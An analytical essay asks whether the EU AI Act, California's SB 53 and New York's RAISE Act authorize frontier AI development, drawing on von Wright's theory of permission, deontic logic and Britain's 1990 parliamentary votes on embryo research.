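# Do frontier AI laws authorize the development they regulate?

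## What it means for a law to authorize an activity

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. To train one, a developer runs software that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well, then uses reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The few companies that work at this level include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States and several laboratories in China. The work is expensive. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

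Because training takes so much hardware, legislators have used training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, to define which models a law covers. This measure is practical because a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's SB 53 reserves the term "frontier model" for models with general output, a wide range of tasks, broad training data and more than 10^26 training operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. New York's law uses the same threshold.

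The 10^26 threshold is quickly becoming outdated. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. California's broad method of counting operations does not put these models over the threshold, because the figure already includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A reply there pointed out that the largest models may still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Some models at the frontier therefore fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model, and anyone who thinks SB 53 authorizes frontier AI has to explain what it does for them.

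The three enacted laws that matter most here are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, all of which put duties on developers. The AI Act contains rules for what it calls general-purpose AI models and classes the most capable of them as posing "systemic risk". SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, made California the first American state with a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Whether the three laws also amount to a democratic decision that companies may build frontier AI, or only attach conditions to something companies were already doing, depends largely on what "authorize" means.

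### Three senses of "legitimize"

Critics and supporters alike sometimes describe a law as "legitimizing" AI development. The word covers at least three different claims.

In one sense, a law authorizes an activity by making it legal when it was previously illegal or its legal status was doubtful. Frontier AI laws had little to legalize, because companies had lawfully trained large language models for years before any legislature passed a statute about them.

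Another claim is that the law gives an activity democratic authorization. This means that a body entitled to decide for the people affected has decided, through the law, that the activity may go ahead, and that it could realistically have refused. A committee of developers could approve frontier training, but it wouldn't necessarily be entitled to decide for anyone else. A parliament might have that entitlement, but if it had no practical means of refusing, it would only be acknowledging that the training was going ahead.

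The remaining claim is about perceived legitimacy, the extent to which people regard an activity as acceptable or properly decided, whether or not they are right. Researchers can study it with surveys and experiments. A law might raise perceived legitimacy simply by existing, because people see an official framework and assume that someone in charge has looked into the activity.

The three do not always occur together. Crossing an empty street against the light is illegal in many cities, but almost everyone accepts it. Many lawful business practices have never been approved by a vote and annoy most of the people who encounter them. Arguments about AI predictably confuse legality with public acceptance. Someone complains that SB 53 legitimized a dangerous industry, meaning that the public now feels reassured, and is told that training was already legal. That is true, but it does not address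 the complaint about public reassurance.

### Weak and strong permission

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright developed a vocabulary to distinguish an act that nobody has forbidden from an act that somebody has allowed. In "The Analysis of Norms", a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), he started from the observation that nobody can list in advance everything people might do, because new kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change. For example, he wrote that people could not get drunk before someone discovered how to distil alcohol, although beer is older than distilling. Once a new kind of act exists, a law-giver may consider whether to command, permit or prohibit it, but every law-giver will leave the status of a great many acts unconsidered.

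Weak permission is only the absence of a rule forbidding an act. Strong permission also requires the act to be "subject to norm", which means, roughly, that the authority has "considered its normative status and decided to permit it". Von Wright added that the authority can give strong permission without being aware of it, because the permission may follow logically from other rules it has issued. If the duties in a statute logically implied that companies may train frontier models, a legislature could have granted strong permission without voting on a sentence that said so.

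Lawyers in many countries apply to private persons the principle that everything not forbidden is permitted, and apply the reverse to public bodies, which need a legal power for whatever they do. Von Wright thought the principle could mean two things. It may only limit the authority's right to punish, or it may be a real, if odd, permissive rule that covers every act the legal order does not already forbid. A legal order may or may not contain such a rule, and one that does has no gaps. Under von Wright's definition, the rule gives strong permission to all those acts, including ones nobody has thought about. Frontier training therefore had strong permission in such an order before any legislator had heard of it, so the permission is no evidence of a decision about AI. Democratic authorization requires both strong permission and an actual choice by the right people.

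The opposite principle, that everything not permitted is forbidden, cannot hold for both acts and omissions. If no rule permitted doing something and no rule permitted leaving it undone, both would be forbidden and nobody could comply. The principle can hold if it covers only acts, so that doing anything without permission is forbidden. Licensing schemes apply this narrower version to a single activity. An authority may grant or refuse a licence after judging the activity, which is forbidden until the licence is granted. Registration leaves the activity permitted by default, though the developer must file information before acting. The authority cannot refuse a complete filing on the merits.

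Strong permissions also differ in how much they give the holder. The weakest, in von Wright's scheme, is toleration, where the authority will not interfere with an act but does not undertake to protect anyone from interference by others. A permission becomes a right when the authority also forbids others to hinder the act, and a claim when it commands them to make the act possible. His example is a constitutional right to work in a country where no employer has a job to offer. Nobody is hindering the unemployed man, but his right is of no use to him unless someone has a duty to find him work.

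Preemption, in which a law made by a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules on the same matter, falls somewhere on this scale. According to the bill-tracking service LegiPlex, SB 53 bars local laws adopted after 1 January 2025 that regulate frontier developers. A developer in California therefore has a little more than toleration, at least in relation to local governments.

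Not everyone accepts that strong permission is a separate kind of norm. Von Wright himself rejected the view that permission is merely the absence of a prohibition, but he took no definite stand on whether a more careful definition in terms of prohibitions would work. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued in *Directives and Norms* (1968) that permission can be defined as the negation of obligation. *Overcoming von Wright's anxiety* (2024) tries to settle the dispute by examining the relations between permission-holders and other people. If Ross was right, a clause declaring that companies may train frontier models would add nothing to the logic of a legal code beyond removing any ban. Democratic authorization would still depend on whether legislators considered the matter and voted on it.

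### Why a conditional duty implies no permission

Frontier AI laws consist largely of conditional duties. The central duty in California's SB 53, as worded in the Legislature's digest, is that a large frontier developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Does a conditional duty like this imply that the company may develop frontier models?

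Everyday law suggests that imposing a duty on people who do something does not authorize them to do it. A driver who hits a parked car must leave a name and address, but nobody concludes from this that drivers may hit parked cars. Von Wright's analysis of norms explains why. In the order "if it starts raining, shut the window", shutting the window is the content, or what the order requires. Rain is only the condition under which the order applies, and the order does not permit it. In a simplified version of SB 53, publishing is the content and training is the condition.

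Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, allows a proof. Let F stand for "the company trains a frontier model" and P for "the company publishes a framework", and write O(…) for "it is obligatory that …". The statutory duty becomes O(F → P): it is obligatory that if the company trains, it publishes. The benchmark system in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) defines F as permissible when O(not F) is false, meaning the company has no duty to refrain from training. It also has an inheritance rule: if one statement logically implies another, a duty to make the first true implies a duty to make the second true.

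Now suppose a legislature bans frontier training, so that O(not F) holds. In elementary logic, an if-then statement is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false, so "if the company trains, it publishes" is true whenever the company never trains. Therefore "not F" implies "F → P", and by inheritance O(not F) implies O(F → P). The duty to publish if one trains holds even in a country that forbids training. If that duty implied permission to train, every ban on frontier training would contradict itself by implying permission to train.

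The trouble with this proof is that the same reasoning yields any duty whatever. The ban would also imply that if the company trains, it must *not* publish, or must do something entirely unrelated. Real conditional duties do not follow from a prohibition alone; a legislature has to enact them. Roderick Chisholm exposed the underlying problem in 1963 with an example. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. In English these four sentences are consistent and independent of one another, but the obvious translations into standard deontic logic either contradict each other or make one sentence follow from another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly all specialists now agree with Chisholm that an "ought" operator plus an ordinary if-then cannot express duties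 like these.

The usual repair is a two-place operator, O(P | F), which means "given F, it ought to be that P". On an early account, by Bengt Hansson in 1969, this is true when P holds in the best situations in which F holds. A ban on training then correctly no longer implies a publication duty by itself, but the ban and the duty can still both hold. For example, the best situations overall may contain no frontier training, while in the best situations that do contain it, the company publishes a framework. In that case the company ought not to train, and ought to publish if it does, but neither obligation implies that it may train.

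### Gentle murder

James Forrester gave the most memorable example of such a duty in a 1984 article, "Gentle Murder, or the Adverbial Samaritan". Take a legal code that forbids all murder but treats violent murder as worse than gentle murder. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, lays out what follows, which runs in substance like this:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
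2. It ought to be that if Smith murders Jones, he does it gently.
3. So if Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder Jones gently.
4. Smith does murder Jones.
5. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
6. Murdering someone gently implies murdering them.
7. So, by the inheritance rule, Smith ought to murder Jones.

Line 7 contradicts line 1, since the standard system does not allow both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. The example is about legislation as much as morals, since *Reply to “Forrester's Paradox”* (1986) treats the opening premises as immediate consequences of a system of laws.

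In Forrester's example, a requirement to murder gently does not permit murder, so anyone who argues that a law permits training because it regulates how companies train needs a reason that would not also permit Smith's murder. The example also raises a logical problem, because steps that each seem plausible lead to a *duty* to murder, which is worse than a permission. An AI law that requires companies to train under a published framework can produce the same result. The company trains, so it ought to train under a framework. Training under a framework is training, so the company ought to train. A duty only to publish a framework avoids this problem, since a company can publish one without training anything. A duty to carry out training in a certain way is closer to Forrester's example.

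Some part of the argument must be rejected, and the step from line 2 to line 3 is an obvious candidate. The standard system counts every truth of logic as obligatory, including the empty truth "if Smith murders Jones, he murders Jones". Applied to that truth, the step implies that if Smith murders Jones, he ought to. But rejecting the step is not enough, because the argument can start from line 3, as it does in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*. The remaining options are to block the move from lines 3 and 4 to line 5 or to give up inheritance.

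Blocking the move from a conditional duty to an actual one, even when the condition comes true, makes it unclear what use the conditional duty is. One compromise lets the duty take effect only once the condition is settled and unavoidable. Giving up inheritance, the rule Forrester himself suspected was at fault, also blocks some other unwelcome inferences, such as the one from a duty to post a letter to a duty to post it or burn it, but it weakens the system considerably. Joaquin argues that the whole paradox is ill-formed because duties govern imperatives and not descriptions of what people do, but concedes that the field has reached no consensus.

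The argument about AI laws still holds without the inheritance rule. The proof about banned training uses that rule, so a logician who rejects the rule must reject the proof. But removing a rule from a system never makes more conclusions provable, so if the conditional duty does not imply permission with inheritance, it does not imply permission without it.

### What regulation can communicate

Still, legislators who regulate an activity at length normally presuppose that it will continue, and a reader of their statute may reasonably notice this. No legislature has written detailed rules and reporting requirements for gentle murder. People often convey more than their sentences strictly imply. In most families, a parent who tells a teenager "if you take the car tonight, fill the tank" has given permission to take it.

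Von Wright's last writings offer some support for reading laws this way. Žarnić's *Deontic logic as a study of conditions of rationality in norm-related activities* describes their programme as a study of the conditions that rational norm-giving must satisfy. Such a study covers what people do with norms as well as what follows from them. A rational law-giver who wanted no frontier models would be unlikely to write disclosure rules for the companies that make them.

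California's record is fairly good evidence that its legislators wanted AI development to continue. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), they said they intended to create more transparency. They also anticipated that foundation models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a state collecting evidence for later rules "without freezing a technology" that many people think is economically and scientifically important. The statute also calls for a public computing cluster, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, and legislators trying to halt AI would not want the state to supply computing power.

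It is harder to say how much permission that view conveys. The parent's remark gives permission because the parent controls the car and could have refused. The same form of words conveys much less when the speaker lacks that control, as when a neighbour who has given up, or never had a say, says "if you must play the drums, close the door". A city that hands out clean needles presupposes drug use without approving of it. Deontic logic also distinguishes giving a permission from reporting one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "You may park here for an hour" creates a permission when the traffic authority issues it and only describes one when a passer-by says it. A legislative finding that more models are coming looks more like the passer-by's remark. It could accompany a real decision to let development proceed, or it could describe something legislators never thought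 they could refuse.

### Five questions to ask of each law

Telling those cases apart requires looking at the wording of the duties and also at what the legislature did, what powers it had and what it left to others. Courts face a related problem when they decide whether a statute implies a permission. For any particular law, the answer depends mostly on five questions.

1. Did anyone put permission itself to a vote? Legislators who pass a bill full of conditions have certainly voted on something. It counts for more if there was a clause, an amendment or a motion on which a "no" would have meant that the activity must stop or could not start.

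2. Does the text grant, condition or withhold permission? A sentence providing that developers may train frontier models would grant it. A duty to publish a framework sets a condition, and so does registration. A licensing scheme withholds permission until an authority has judged the case, and a ban withholds it altogether.

3. Does the law stop other bodies from refusing? A legislature can decline to decide and leave cities, states or national governments free to decide for themselves. If it preempts them, it has closed off refusals that others might have made, and it becomes much harder to maintain that it took no position.

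4. Does it reserve a power to stop the activity? Where an official can order a halt to training or to a release, refusal remains a real option after the law has passed, and letting development continue is at least partly a choice. A fine for a missing document is a different thing, because a company that files its documents can carry on whatever anyone thinks of the model.

5. Whom does the legislature represent? Even an explicit vote in favour authorizes an activity only on behalf of people the body is entitled to decide for. California's legislators answer to Californians. The risks that their statute calls catastrophic would not stop at the state line, and whether one electorate can consent to them for everybody else is a question that no drafting in Sacramento can settle.

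## Embryo research in Britain: a parliament votes on whether to permit

In 1990 the British Parliament voted on whether scientists could go on experimenting on human embryos. The research had been under way for about 20 years and was lawful because no statute mentioned it. Members of both Houses could ban it or allow it under licence. They chose licences by large majorities, and the result was the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. The Act made all such research illegal unless a public body licensed it, though campaigners sometimes describe it as having legalised embryo research, as The Christian Institute's *Human Cloning vote* does. Licensed scientists did, however, have much firmer permission than anyone had had before.

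### Research without a law

Embryo research developed alongside in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory dish and place the embryo in a woman's womb. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in July 1978. In 1982 ministers set up a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. They published its findings on 18 July 1984, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament. The *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (Department of Health & Social Security, 1984) is usually called the Warnock report.

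The committee's sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a professor of theology. They asked directly whether anyone should be allowed to experiment on embryos. They considered how it is right to treat an embryo but declined to say when life begins, which they regarded as a mixture of fact and moral judgement. Thirteen concluded that research should continue, largely because advances in treating infertility had depended on it. They wanted a new body, independent of government, to license research, and a criminal penalty for anyone who did it without a licence.

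The committee also proposed that nobody should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, not counting time frozen. It admitted that development is continuous and has no obvious biological stopping point. Among the witnesses, the British Medical Association favoured 14 days, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists favoured 17, when early neural development begins. People who thought that only pain mattered could have accepted a limit of about three weeks, shortly before the neural tube begins to close. The committee based its limit on the primitive streak, a heaping-up of cells that appears at about day 15. This is the last stage at which identical twins can form, so the committee took it to mark the start of an individual's development. Members wanted a precise limit partly "to allay public anxiety", and a limit in days is also practical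 because an inspector can check it.

Three members opposed all embryo research. They thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it, and they predicted that any limits would erode. Four others accepted research on "spare" embryos left over from treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. The committee therefore supported research by thirteen to three, but supported creating embryos for it by only nine to seven.

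### Powell's attempt at a ban

Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister who by then sat for a Northern Irish constituency, read the report with "revulsion and repugnance". His Unborn Children (Protection) Bill would have made it a crime to create or possess an IVF embryo except to enable a named woman to have a child. Two doctors would apply to the Secretary of State, who, Powell said, would have to approve automatically. The bill would therefore have banned research but required little more than registration for treatment. The Labour MP Jo Richardson objected that the text also left the minister free to refuse treatment.

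In the debate reported in Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1985), Powell pointed out that anyone who wanted to allow research under licence would also have to forbid research without one: "In order to permit, it would also be necessary to prohibit." His opponents had less reason to stress this. Powell was indignant that MPs might surrender their judgement to a panel of experts who would decide case by case. He also asked the House to assume that the research would yield useful knowledge, and to ban it anyway. That was a fair way to put the question, since it acknowledged that a ban would mean giving up useful knowledge.

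Petitioners had collected 2 million signatures against the research in less than two months. Richardson accepted the number but doubted that many signatories knew the embryo on day one was smaller than the point of a pin. She instead cited the National Federation of Women's Institutes, which had debated the research in its county federations and "reluctantly" accepted it under licence up to day 14.

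On 15 February 1985 the Commons gave Powell's bill a second reading, the vote on its general principle, by 238 to 66 (Hansard, 1985). The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) concluded that the vote had probably destroyed the Warnock report's chances of forming the basis of a law. But this was a private member's bill, and such bills usually die unless the government gives them time. Most of the Cabinet had abstained, according to The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985), and the government never gave the bill that time. On 7 June a supporter had a motion ready to let the House sit until it finished the bill. Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 7 June 1985* (1985) lists a very long debate about a by-election before it, and he could not move his motion until 2.15 in the afternoon. The bill never became law. Ken Hargreaves, an MP who wanted the ban, later complained in Hansard that a minority's tactics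 had thwarted the will of Parliament.

### Two versions of clause 11

Meanwhile, research continued under a voluntary licensing authority that the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists and the Medical Research Council set up in 1985. The authority had no legal powers, but as far as ministers knew, it had approved all embryo research in Britain. Kenneth Clarke, the Health Secretary, told MPs in 1990 that "there is no law on the subject", according to Hansard. A scientist could lawfully have tried to clone a person or to cross a human with an animal.

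The government's bill reached the House of Lords with two alternative versions of clause 11, leaving Parliament to decide whether to permit embryo research. Both versions allowed a new Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to license treatment and storage, but only one allowed it to license research. Another clause prohibited anyone from creating, keeping or using an embryo without a licence, so embryo research would become unlawful if Parliament chose the version that omitted it. The government took no collective view on which version Parliament should adopt.

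The Lords voted first, on 8 February 1990, with no party whips. The Duke of Norfolk moved to delete the version of the clause that allowed research and lost by 80 votes to 234 (Hansard, 1990). The Lords then removed the version that banned it. Sir Geoffrey Howe, the Leader of the Commons, had promised MPs "an exactly similar choice" (Hansard, 1990), so he tabled amendments to restore the ban. On 23 April, again on a free vote, the Commons rejected the ban by 364 to 193 and then approved the clause by 362 to 189.

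Howe tabled the amendment only so that others could vote for it, and he voted against it himself. Margaret Thatcher also voted against it, as did the next three prime ministers, one Conservative and two Labour. Ian Paisley and John Hume, who disagreed about most things in Northern Irish politics, both voted for the ban.

The Commons had apparently reversed itself in five years. It is hard to say how many MPs changed their minds, because only 304 voted in 1985, compared with 557 on Howe's amendment, and there was a general election between the two votes.

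### How the Act works

Section 3 prohibits anyone from creating an embryo outside the body, or keeping or using one there, "except in pursuance of a licence". Section 11 allows the Authority to grant licences for treatment, storage and research "and no other". The free votes decided whether research would be on that list.

An applicant has no right to a licence. A committee of the Authority "may" grant one if it is satisfied with the applicant, the supervisor and the premises, which it must normally inspect first. Under the scheme Clarke described to MPs, a licence covers one specified project, and the work must appear necessary or desirable for a listed purpose, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage. The Authority can vary, suspend or revoke the licence, and the holder can appeal.

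The Authority also cannot license certain activities, however good the reason. Nobody may keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears, which the Act treats as happening no later than 14 days after the egg and sperm are mixed. Nobody may place a human embryo in an animal, or replace the nucleus of an embryo's cell with one taken from a person or another embryo. Ministers can add prohibitions by regulation. Breaking the main prohibitions is a criminal offence.

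### Who decided, and who could still refuse

By the five questions set out earlier, the Act is a strong case of authorization. Parliament voted on whether to permit embryo research separately from the rest of the bill, so nobody had to accept the research to get rules for IVF clinics. The Act forbids the research by default and provides a way to permit it. In von Wright's terms, research had weak permission before 1990, and a licensed project afterwards had strong permission, which came from a decision about embryo research in particular.

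The Act did little to stop others from refusing to allow embryo research or take part in it. Scotland and Wales had no legislatures in 1990 for it to override, and its section on conscientious objection protects people who do not want to take part. The Act also did not affect other countries. Norfolk told the Lords that Denmark, Ireland, Norway, Portugal and two Australian states had already banned such research, which is also fair evidence that Britain could have banned it.

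Parliament kept a power to stop the research but gave most of it to an appointed body, the Authority. Some peers disliked this. Norfolk proposed that the Secretary of State should grant the licences, and the Earl of Perth warned that ministers would otherwise answer awkward questions with "It is not our affair". Lord Grantchester, with thalidomide in mind, wanted the minister to be able to shut down a whole class of activity quickly. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Mackay, replied that ministers lacked the expertise to judge individual cases, that they would choose the Authority's members, and that the Authority could itself revoke a licence that turned out badly. The movers withdrew both amendments. Powell's complaint about surrendered judgement therefore applies to individual projects, but much less to whether the research should be permitted at all, which Parliament had decided itself.

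It is harder to say whom Parliament represented. MPs answer to British voters, which would be enough on most matters, but opponents of the research thought the embryo had the most at stake, and it could neither vote nor consent. Supporters denied that an embryo before day 14 was a person whom anyone could represent. The vote gave the country a rule without settling that disagreement. A dissenter could accept Parliament's right to make the rule and still think it permitted killing.

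### What critics thought was missing

Norfolk claimed to speak for most of the public, citing a Gallup poll from December 1989 that found a majority against embryo experiments. The Archbishop of York, John Habgood, suspected that people asked in the street pictured "fiendish doctors experimenting on poor little screaming embryos". Neither could show what the public would have thought after hearing the arguments. The poll is evidence against the claim that the research was popular, but representatives can authorize something unpopular.

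A more technical complaint was that the free votes offered too few options. Mackay conceded during the Lords debate that the drafting produced a "clear-cut choice" and left out intermediate positions, including the Chief Rabbi's view that scientists should use only embryos left over from treatment. Warnock's committee had split nine to seven on this point. On 20 June 1990 the Labour MP Frank Field told the Commons that he was proposing "a third option" (Hansard). He would have barred scientists from creating embryos except in the course of providing treatment, and he feared "embryo farms" without such a limit. Field accepted that the House had decided to allow research and said he only wanted to write the best current practice into law. The Act's absolute prohibitions do not include his limit, but Parliament had the option before it when it was considering the bill, which answers part of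 the complaint.

The most serious objection is that practice had already shaped the choice. Habgood, who supported research, said the Lords were considering whether the arguments against it were strong enough to justify a ban, not whether to allow it, "because research is already going on". He insisted that the difference was not just one of wording, and he was right, because it moved the burden of proof onto the opponents. IVF babies already existed, so supporters could ask how anyone could welcome them while condemning the experiments that had made them possible. Mackay reported another argument, that a ban would drive scientists abroad.

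This pressure grew in the five years after Powell's bill failed. By April 1990 doctors were learning to select female embryos for couples at risk of passing on a disease that affects only boys, and Clarke discussed the work in the Commons. Virginia Bottomley, the junior health minister, cited five years of voluntary licensing as a reason to trust statutory licensing. Both developments came during years when the law would have prohibited much of the research if the 1985 majority had got its way. Hargreaves could reasonably have said that his side lost in 1990 partly because the bill failed in 1985.

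Existing practice made permission easier to give, as it does in most legislation, but MPs and peers could still have refused it. The research was already under way in 1985, when most of the MPs who voted were willing to stop it. In 1990 the ban was fully drafted, members had a free vote, and a majority for Howe's amendment would have put the ban into the bill.

Parliament had to return to the subject in December 2000, when ministers proposed regulations to add the study of serious disease to the purposes for which the Authority could license research. A minister assured MPs that the regulations would not license reproductive cloning (Hansard, 2000). Warnock's dissenters had predicted this sort of expansion, although it came through another free vote and left the 14-day limit unchanged. A later parliamentary review found that the Act's foundations were "still sound" but that the law was struggling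 to keep up with technology (Progress Educational Trust, *science and technology report opens debate on assisted reproduction laws*).

The test for frontier AI laws is therefore whether legislators voted on the development itself when a "no" vote would have stopped it, and whether anyone kept the power to refuse it afterwards.

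## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives fairly strong evidence that a legislature has authorized companies to sell frontier models, but much weaker evidence that it has authorized them to train those models. One of the Act's purposes is to promote the uptake of AI, and it limits national governments' power to keep AI out. But it does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market, which is when most frontier training happens.

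The Act is a regulation, so it applies in all 27 member states without national legislation. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which consists of ministers from national governments, adopted it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office.

### Duties without a licence

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on OpenAI's GPT models. Much of the argument about national bans depends on this distinction.

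Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to judge before a model exists, so the Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's guidelines for model providers (2025) give two ways to estimate the number of operations. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, their running time and the share of their capacity in use. In its simplest form, the architecture method multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training run, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

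A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider can argue that it is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold after considering its users, autonomy and access to tools. This makes the European definition less fragile than one based on compute alone. Some of the 2026 Claude models that Kaplan placed below 10^26 operations may still exceed 10^25, and the Commission could designate others based on their capabilities. The Commission can also change the threshold, though Parliament or the Council can revoke this power or object to a change within three months.

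Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also keep technical documentation and give information about the model to companies that build on it, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks they find. These providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to meet them for models that were already on the market.

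A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, but it does not have to apply for approval or wait for a reply before it trains or sells the model. This is much closer to registration than to the British rules for embryo research after 1990, under which researchers could not start a project until a committee had approved it.

### How far the duties reach back into training

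Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they reach the market or enter service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads this as excluding everything before deployment, from experiments and planning to the pre-training that produces a base model and the post-training that improves it. These activities make up nearly all of what people mean by building a frontier model.

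Several duties nonetheless affect a company while it is still training a model. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power in advance (recital 112). The company must also publish a summary of its training data, which is hard to do unless it kept track of the data as it went along. Its copyright policy must satisfy EU law even if it trained the model outside the EU. The security duties cover the model's whole lifecycle (recital 115). According to the legal information service Lexis+, the Commission accepts that some duties relate to the development stage.

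These provisions are compatible if the duties attach to a planned sale. A developer that plans to sell in Europe has to prepare during training, just as someone who plans to sell a house may need to photograph the wiring before the plaster goes on, even where the law regulates only the sale. Under this reading, a developer that trains a very large model and never offers it in Europe has no duties to the Commission.

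Companies also use new models themselves before selling them. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model used only for internal processes can be exempt, but not if it poses systemic risk. But "putting into service" means use in the EU, so a company that uses a new model only in its Californian offices probably stays outside the Act. Apollo Research considers it uncertain how the Act applies to general-purpose models used internally.

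### The free-movement argument

The best textual argument that the Act authorizes AI development comes from recital 1, one of the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law. In it, the European Parliament and Council wrote that the Act ensures free movement of AI-based goods and services across borders and so stops national governments from "imposing restrictions on the development, marketing and use" of AI systems, unless the Act expressly allows them.

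Read at face value, this sentence takes away the power of 27 national parliaments to refuse, which goes well beyond setting conditions. A company that follows the rules would have something close to what von Wright called a right, at least against national governments. The sentence also mentions development, which most of the Act does not.

But the recital is about AI systems, and under recital 97, models are not systems on their own. Recitals also have no binding force by themselves. The EU's Court of Justice uses them to interpret the articles but does not let them contradict the articles.

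For the sale of models, the Act's articles lead to much the same result as the recital. Article 1 lists "harmonised rules for the placing on the market of general-purpose AI models" among the Act's contents, and once the EU has fully harmonised a subject, member states generally cannot add requirements of their own. If the Dutch parliament banned the sale of every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, including models whose providers met all their duties under the Act, a developer would have a very good case against the ban.

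Suppose the Dutch parliament instead banned training runs of that size in the Netherlands. The developer would cite recital 1. The government would cite Article 2(8) and reply that the Act can hardly stop a country from regulating an activity the Act does not cover. The developer could answer that lawmakers left research out to protect it, since they wrote in recital 25 that the Act "should not undermine research and development activity", and a national ban would undermine that activity.

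The government probably has the better argument. Article 2(8) also requires research to comply with other applicable EU law, so lawmakers only exempted such research from this Act and did not declare all of it lawful. A Dutch training ban would still have to satisfy the EU treaties, which protect the freedom to set up a business and provide services. But governments can restrict those freedoms for sufficiently good public reasons, so the ban might survive.

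National governments also keep some power to regulate the sale and use of AI. The Act does not affect their powers over national security, and Article 2(11) lets them give workers more protection from employers' use of AI. Recital 9 leaves room for national laws that serve other legitimate purposes, such as protecting children, by limiting the use of AI systems.

Guarantees of free movement are also routine in EU law. The rules on toys and lifts contain them, and nobody describes those rules as a democratic decision that lifts should exist. The comparison with AI is slightly unfair, because there was no serious proposal to do without lifts, but it shows that lawmakers can guarantee market access out of habit, without debating whether the product should exist.

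### What the Act does not make lawful

Opponents of the authorization reading can point to recital 63, under which classifying a system as high-risk should not be taken to mean that other EU laws or national laws allow its use. The high-risk category covers uses such as policing and border control. A police force that meets all the high-risk requirements may therefore still be breaking data protection law.

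The recital gives them only limited support. It concerns high-risk systems, whereas the model rules classify models by systemic risk, and it covers use, not training. Recital 137 is broader, since it states that meeting the transparency duties does not make a use lawful even under the AI Act itself, but it too is about systems. A defender of the authorization reading could reply that lawmakers wrote these disclaimers for systems and could have written one for models but did not.

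The Act's treatment of copyright provides better evidence about training. Recital 105 notes that developers need vast amounts of text, images and other data, and that using protected work requires the rightsholder's permission unless an exception applies. Recital 108 states that the Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright. A developer therefore cannot answer a copyright claim by showing that it complied with the Act. The Act gives no general permission to train that overrides other people's rights, but the EU may still have decided that training can go ahead within those rights.

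The Act's legal basis also bears on what lawmakers were deciding. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power to, and most of the AI Act rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers measures to make the single market work. Recital 3 says that some member states had begun exploring their own AI rules and that differing national rules would fragment the market. So lawmakers were deciding that Europe should have one set of rules, and were at most considering in the background whether it should have frontier models at all.

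This is good evidence of their purpose, but it does not show that they lacked the power to refuse. The Court of Justice struck down a broad EU ban on tobacco advertising in 2000 because it went beyond the single-market power. In 2004 the court held that the same power supported a ban on selling certain tobacco products for oral use. Parliament and the Council could therefore probably have banned the sale of frontier models. A ban on training models that nobody meant to sell would have been much harder to defend.

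### The argument from Article 5

Article 5 bans some AI practices, including manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but it does not ban frontier models. One can argue that lawmakers must have accepted frontier models, because they knew about them and left them off the list of what Europe would not accept.

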